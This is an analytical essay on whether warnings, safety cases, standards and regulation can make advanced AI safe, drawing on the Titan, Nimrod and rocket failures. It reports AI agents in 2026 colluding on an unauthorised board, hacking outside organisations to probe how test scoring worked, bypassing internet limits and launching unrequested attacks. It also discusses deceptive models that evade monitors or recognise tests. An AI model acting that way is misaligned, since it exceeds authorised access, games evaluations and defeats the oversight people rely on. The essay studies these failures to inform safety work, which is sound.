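The submarine comparison addresses the hope that people will notice trouble in time. OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in the *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Another page on the book's website, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, describes how the company responded to doubts about the hull by fitting sensors to detect damage. In 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds, and OceanGate fired him.

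In July 2022, passengers on the submersible *Titan* heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company made several more deep dives with it before it imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard.

The story of the *Titan* only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that warnings are of little use without a theory to interpret them. Lochridge correctly identified the danger without a complete theory of carbon fibre, and he asked for a scan of the hull before anyone dived in it. Independent inspectors already certified other deep-diving submersibles, but OceanGate chose not to have the *Titan* certified. A rule to stop diving after an unexplained bang would have required no theory. The warnings failed because the company had no such rule and its chief executive, Stockton Rush, could overrule anyone who objected.

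### Whether analogies are enough

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables and analogies instead of the evidence it needs. They run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint is serious. If a theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, nothing observable today could prove it wrong.

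They give the example of a co-worker who brings homemade biscuits to the office. He could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. Similarly, millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

This criticism of the historical comparisons is right. A lost lander shows that capable engineers can fail when they can't test under real conditions, but it is not evidence of what an AI will want. Yudkowsky and Soares need separate evidence for that. Their website lists AI systems that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. One reader of their essay answered that a superintelligence with human faults could be just as dangerous.

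The good behaviour of present AI systems is also weaker evidence about more powerful systems than it seems. A system that could not win would gain little by attacking people, so both sides of the debate expect it to behave well most of the time. Barnett and colleagues also argue by analogy, citing cars, aeroplanes and electricity as technologies that people made safe through repeated corrections. But none of these could have killed everyone before the next correction.

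People who work on machine learning raise a different objection, that comparing neural networks with rockets exaggerates how precise a network's makers need to be. A rocket with fuel tanks twice the intended size would probably explode, but researchers can often double a network's size or its training data and get a better network.

The reply is that this tolerance applies to a network's abilities, whereas alignment concerns its aims. A rocket's navigation tolerates far less error. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another treated the figures as newton seconds. The numbers were off by a factor of 4.45, and the orbiter reached Mars at a height of about 57 kilometres instead of the planned 226.

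Experience with language models gives some support to each side. In April 2025, OpenAI made a modest change to ChatGPT's training, and the new version worked as well as before on most tasks but flattered its users absurdly. The change had redirected the model's behavior without making it less capable. But users noticed within days, and OpenAI restored the earlier version.

### Steps and the last step

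Developers have typically improved AI through corrections like that one, and this is the basis for the objection that there will be many attempts. Barnett and colleagues note that OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They say Microsoft is in such a position now, since nobody could easily shut it down but it can't take over the world.

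Barak also expects capabilities to grow continuously. He thinks that if a tendency to deceive people grew with them, people would see it in increasingly large failures. There would be no warning only if the systems hid their intentions every time while still failing at other tasks. He thinks people are more likely to have many chances and miss them all than to have only one and miss it.

The book's website offers an analogy with dragons, which would turn on their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. This adds little because the case is imaginary. A better reply, in a comment beneath *A non-review*, is that even if progress is continuous, a method developed where "you can observe your failures and learn from them" must still work where failure kills the observer.

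Another comment describes the difficulty more precisely. Suppose that deceptive systems above some level of ability, X, can reliably avoid detection, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only the deceptive systems below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. Deceptive systems between X and Y would pass every test. Ariane 4's flights were similarly uninformative about Ariane 5, however many succeeded.

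This reply shows how warnings could stop before the danger arrives, but not that they will. If the ability to hide develops late, or if systems from different companies don't cooperate, X may be close to Y or above it. Barak's view is more plausible for systems that act often in the open, where one slip can expose them. It is less comforting if developers move from X to Y in months, because they would have little time to study what they found.

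### The breaches of 2026

Events in 2026 have tested part of this disagreement. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using computer tools) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

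METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

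Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

These incidents fit Barak's prediction that failures would become visible well before they became catastrophic. They also left records, so METR's investigators knew far more about the agents than NASA's knew about the Polar Lander's last minute. But the developers learned of the incidents late. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after it ended, and Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest tests it covered. A faster or more harmful attack would have been over before anyone responded.

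The developers did respond. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). These two companies no longer fit the complaint on Yudkowsky and Soares's website that AI companies haven't meaningfully reacted to warnings, although a similar complaint about OceanGate was fair.

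The responses may not have fixed the problem. On 20 September, little more than three weeks after OpenAI's largest run could resume, an agent in training got around a limit on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

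OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Giving up a planned release costs a company far more than investigating an accident, so this decision is the best evidence that a warning can change what a developer does.

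Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute suggest that the tendency had not gone away. In a simulation, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Part of the increase may come from the newer model's greater skill at completing attacks rather than a greater tendency to try them. Even so, if engineers had understood and removed the fault, it should have become rarer.

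None of these incidents tested the last step, because OpenAI and Anthropic could still switch off their agents and retrain their models. The breaches show that warnings can arrive and that companies will sometimes stop because of them, but not whether a more capable system would give the same warnings. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the company to judge when it had enough.

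## Carrying safety standards over to AI

An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that it has enough safeguards, whereas OpenAI can decide this for itself. The aircraft maker and the regulator both work from written standards. Since about 2024, standards bodies have been trying to extend this arrangement to machine learning. AI companies have also borrowed the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

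### Why a trained network fits badly

A driverless forklift truck in a warehouse might use a neural network to decide from camera pictures whether a person is in the way. The truck must stop for people, but its developers can't break this requirement down into the detailed requirements that DO-178C calls for. They use a set of labelled pictures instead of a specification. If no picture shows somebody kneeling to tie a shoelace, a reviewer may not notice the omission, because there is no written specification to check.

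A reviewer can't trace the requirement that the truck stop for people to a particular part of the network, since most weights affect its response to many different pictures. Coverage tests don't help much either, because the program that multiplies inputs by the weights and adds the results is short and makes few decisions. A handful of pictures may run every line of it, giving the developers full coverage but almost no evidence that the truck meets the requirement.

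Retraining a network to fix one fault can introduce another. Suppose the truck misses workers in new orange vests, and its developers train it on pictures of them. This can change every weight slightly, so the truck may now miss somebody it used to recognise. Engineers can often show which parts of ordinary software a change affects and retest only those, but after retraining a network they have to test all of its behaviour again.

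### Limits on use and conventional safeguards

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on using AI in systems covered by standards such as IEC 61508. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for Class I. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify the properties the system needs and find other ways to achieve them. For Class III, no suitable methods are known. The report also distinguishes between networks that make safety decisions, networks that engineers use only as design tools, and networks kept apart from the safety functions. It suggests having a conventional program or device keep the network's output within safe limits or switch to a simpler backup.

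The forklift truck shows how this can work. Suppose it also has a laser scanner that cuts the motor and applies the brakes when anything comes within 2 metres, whether it is a person or a pallet. If the brakes act after 0.3 seconds and slow the truck by 1 metre per second every second, its stopping distance in metres from a speed of v metres per second is

0.3v + v²/2

At 1.5 metres per second the truck stops in about 1.6 metres, so the scanner can prevent a collision even if the network fails to detect the person. At 3 metres per second the truck needs 5.4 metres to stop, and the scanner acts too late. An engineer can check this without knowing anything about the network, but the result holds only if the truck keeps to its speed limit.

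ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to road vehicles. Developers define the situations in which the vehicle will operate and derive requirements for the AI from them. They also set requirements for the training and test data. If a car will drive at night, for example, the data must include enough pictures taken in the dark. Developers must also analyse how the AI could make mistakes and monitor it after release.

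European aviation guidance is more cautious. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. Developers have to describe the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, test the network on data they did not use for training, and prevent it from learning in service. An aircraft in flight can't stop when something seems wrong, as a forklift truck can, so a pilot or a conventional system has to be able to take over. In November 2025 the agency published its first detailed proposals for public comment.

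These documents suit a machine with a narrow task better than a general-purpose model. Even for the forklift truck, the operating conditions cover what people think is important, such as dry floors and good light, but the network may depend on something nobody listed, such as the colour of a vest. Customers use a chatbot for almost anything, so its developers can't narrow the conditions much. There is also no simple device that recognises a harmful answer the way a scanner detects an obstacle.

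### Building a safety case

Developers who follow a standard can show that they did the required work. In a safety case, they have to explain why that work makes the system safe enough. British law has required such arguments from operators of large chemical plants since 1984 and from operators of offshore oil platforms since the 1990s.

The first step is to make a safety claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, the forklift truck's owner might claim that in one dry, well-lit warehouse, at no more than 1.5 metres per second, the truck will hit somebody less than once in 100 years. If people step into its path 1,000 times a year, that means a collision in fewer than one in 100,000 of these encounters.

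The argument then connects the claim to the evidence. The truck hits somebody only if the network and the scanner both fail. If each fails in one encounter in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in one encounter in a million, which is a tenth of the rate the claim allows.

The owner then needs evidence for each part of the argument. If the network recognises the person in 3,000 staged encounters without a miss, the owner can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters. Records of similar scanners provide the scanner's failure rate, and brake tests on the loaded truck confirm the stopping distance.

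Finally, somebody who did not write the case looks for reasons to doubt it. The staged encounters may not have included anyone kneeling. A person may step out from behind a rack only a metre ahead, too close for the truck to stop. Loose plastic wrapping may cover the camera and the scanner together. If the wrapping did this in one encounter in 10,000, the truck would hit somebody about once in ten years, which is ten times as often as the claim allows. The owner could fit a device that stops the truck when the scanner is covered, lower the speed limit near racks, and revise the case. The owner would have to review the case again after retraining the network or rearranging the warehouse.

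### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute began publishing work on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. That November, it helped produce a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The developer lists ways the model could help a hacker, chooses test tasks that represent them, and shows that the model fails those tasks. The argument no longer works once a model can do them.

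In January 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, several of them at the institute, sketched a safety case for a more capable model, arguing that safeguards would stop the model if it tried to steal data. A red team (people who play the attacker) tests this by replacing the model with one designed to try as hard as it can to steal data. The test resembles the steamboat inspectors' water test because it puts more strain on the safeguards than the developer expects in use, and nobody needs to know why a model might misbehave. But a red team can't be sure that it attacks harder than a future model would, whereas an inspector knew exactly how much extra pressure he had applied.

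In 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but not all of the reasoning. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches certain levels of ability.

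OpenAI went further after the breaches of 2026. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

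The guidelines are mostly practical. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, check whether it recognises when it is being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of its actions. They should also have their own models try to break out of the isolated environments used for training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any one should be able to veto the training run. The run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

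These rules cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought they would be a great improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried that they list known risks, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of. He also wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

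OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, was training frontier models without live internet access, and no longer relied on isolation alone to contain them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days and that OpenAI had built a control system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

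On 16 November OpenAI had also signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. As thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess these claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
2. Models don't do so in demanding tests.
3. Models have not tried to do so while working inside the company.
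4. If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts is good evidence only if OpenAI's monitors would have noticed an attempt. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

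### The Nimrod inquiry

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that was at about 400°C, in a part of the aircraft the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to a passage reproduced in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the aircraft's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented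 the accident. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise.

Haddon-Cave, by then a High Court judge, told an audience of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Ministry of Defence had left the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, when about 40 percent of the risks were still unresolved, including the one that destroyed XV230.

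He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process instead of the substance. He also warned that the complicated diagrams engineers use to connect claims to evidence, some of them yards long, can make a weak argument look convincing. More fundamentally, he thought that setting out to argue that an aircraft was safe discouraged people from asking what could make it unsafe.

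Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be short and written with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and he proposed renaming them "Risk Cases". UK MAA (2014), a presentation by Britain's Military Aviation Authority, records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and created the authority as a new regulator in April 2010. The new name was among the four it rejected.

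OpenAI's plan avoids some of the faults of the Nimrod safety case, because the company that runs the training writes the safety cases itself and its managers can be held responsible for them. But OpenAI also benefits when a safety case concludes that training may continue, much as the Nimrod's manufacturers had no reason to look hard for flaws in their own design. Someone therefore has to be free to dispute that conclusion.

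In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had helped to lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect, the company has made it harder to find the doubts that a safety case needs.

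### When safeguards share a weakness

OpenAI, like other AI companies, relies on several layers of protection so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose a system has three layers and each fails 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose that a shared weakness is present 5 percent of the time and disables all of them. For each layer still to fail 10 percent of the time overall, it must fail in about 5.3 percent of the remaining cases. All three then fail together

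0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 percent of the time. This is fifty times as often, yet someone who tested each layer separately would measure the same 10 percent as before. The shared weakness also determines how much a fourth layer would help:

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if the first three share the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.1% | 5% |
| Add a layer of the same kind | 0.01% | 5% |
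| Add a layer without the weakness that fails 20% of the time | 0.02% | 1% |

Adding a layer of a different kind reduces the danger by four fifths, even though that layer is twice as unreliable as the others. Another layer of the same kind makes almost no difference, which was the problem with Ariane 5's identical backup unit.

Testing the layers together can expose the weakness. If all three fail together 5 percent of the time, 100 tests have only about a 0.6 percent chance of showing no joint failure. But this estimate holds only if the tests trigger the weakness as often as real use does. An attacker who finds the weakness can make all three layers fail every time.

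A model that recognises tests could create such a weakness. It might behave well in both a safety evaluation and a red-team exercise, so the two results would be less independent than they look. A faulty model could also pass on its faults if developers use it to produce training data or grade another model. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this by calling for developers to trace every such use of a model that turns out to be misaligned.

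### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training methods. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and in the second, another AI rates them according to written principles. The third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai also examined debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty and alter them. The table shows which conditions could make these five techniques fail:

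| Condition | The three cheap techniques | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | No | Unclear | No |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | Two of the three | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model broadly harmful | Yes | Yes | No |
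| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the seven conditions threaten all three techniques that require few resources, so combining them may add little protection. Only the last condition clearly threatens both debate and representation engineering. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining these two, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

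Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about safety techniques, not on experiments. It is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task into easier ones for AI systems. According to their table, this technique doesn't fail through deception or collusion, but according to their text, it may be prone to both. Counting the failure conditions that techniques share also doesn't give a failure rate. Two techniques could be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail in different cases, and nobody knows how likely any of the conditions is. The list of conditions is most useful for showing developers what to test for when they combine techniques.

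Of the seven techniques, iterated amplification and a proposal for an AI that answers questions without pursuing goals have the fewest failure modes in the table. Dung and Mai expect both to reduce performance so much that private companies won't want to use them. They suggest public funding and political action, since a company that gives up performance for safety may fall behind rivals that don't.

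### Audits, licences and liability

By late 2026 some rules for frontier AI were in place, but none worked like aircraft certification. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can demand information, test models and impose fines, but developers don't need its permission to train or release a model.

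The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for AI in high-risk uses, such as safety parts of machinery, though makers can usually assess their own products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed these requirements until December 2027 and August 2028.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, also provides for outside audits. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that the state laws are aimed at models that bring in more than $500 million a year. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord in September, which nobody can enforce.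 The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities, use outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results.

The table compares these rules with two older ones:

| Rule | Who checks | Approval needed first? | What they check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat act of 1852 | Federal inspectors | Yes | A pressure test and a legal limit |
| Aircraft certification | Regulators and engineers they approve | Yes | Detailed published standards |
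| EU AI Act, most powerful models | European Commission | No | General legal duties and a voluntary code of practice |
| Illinois law | Outside auditors | No | Mainly the developer's own safety framework |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | No | The company's own controls |

The American audits resemble the boiler law of 1838 more than that of 1852. The 1838 law gave inspectors no list of things to look for. An AI auditor who has only the developer's framework can check whether the company did what it promised, but not whether that was enough. Haddon-Cave criticised audits of military safety cases for the same reason. A better standard could come from the companies themselves. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, much as engineers eventually produced a code for boilers.

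None of these rules requires AI engineers to hold a licence. OpenAI's proposal for international standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Liability is developing separately. The European directive that makes software a product takes effect in December 2026, and in September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. Compensation is useful for injuries a company can afford to pay for, but it does little to deter a company from risking a disaster whose damages would exceed everything it owns.

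The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July, would apply to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats had won both houses of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what they would do about AI. At a debate on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, arguing that three years is a very long time in AI, as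 Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

OpenAI has also suggested something closer to the steamboats' legal pressure limit. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed capping how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and requiring developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, says the two men did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

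The proposal would measure ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and better models score lower. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that these figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A steamboat inspector could read the pressure on a gauge, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.
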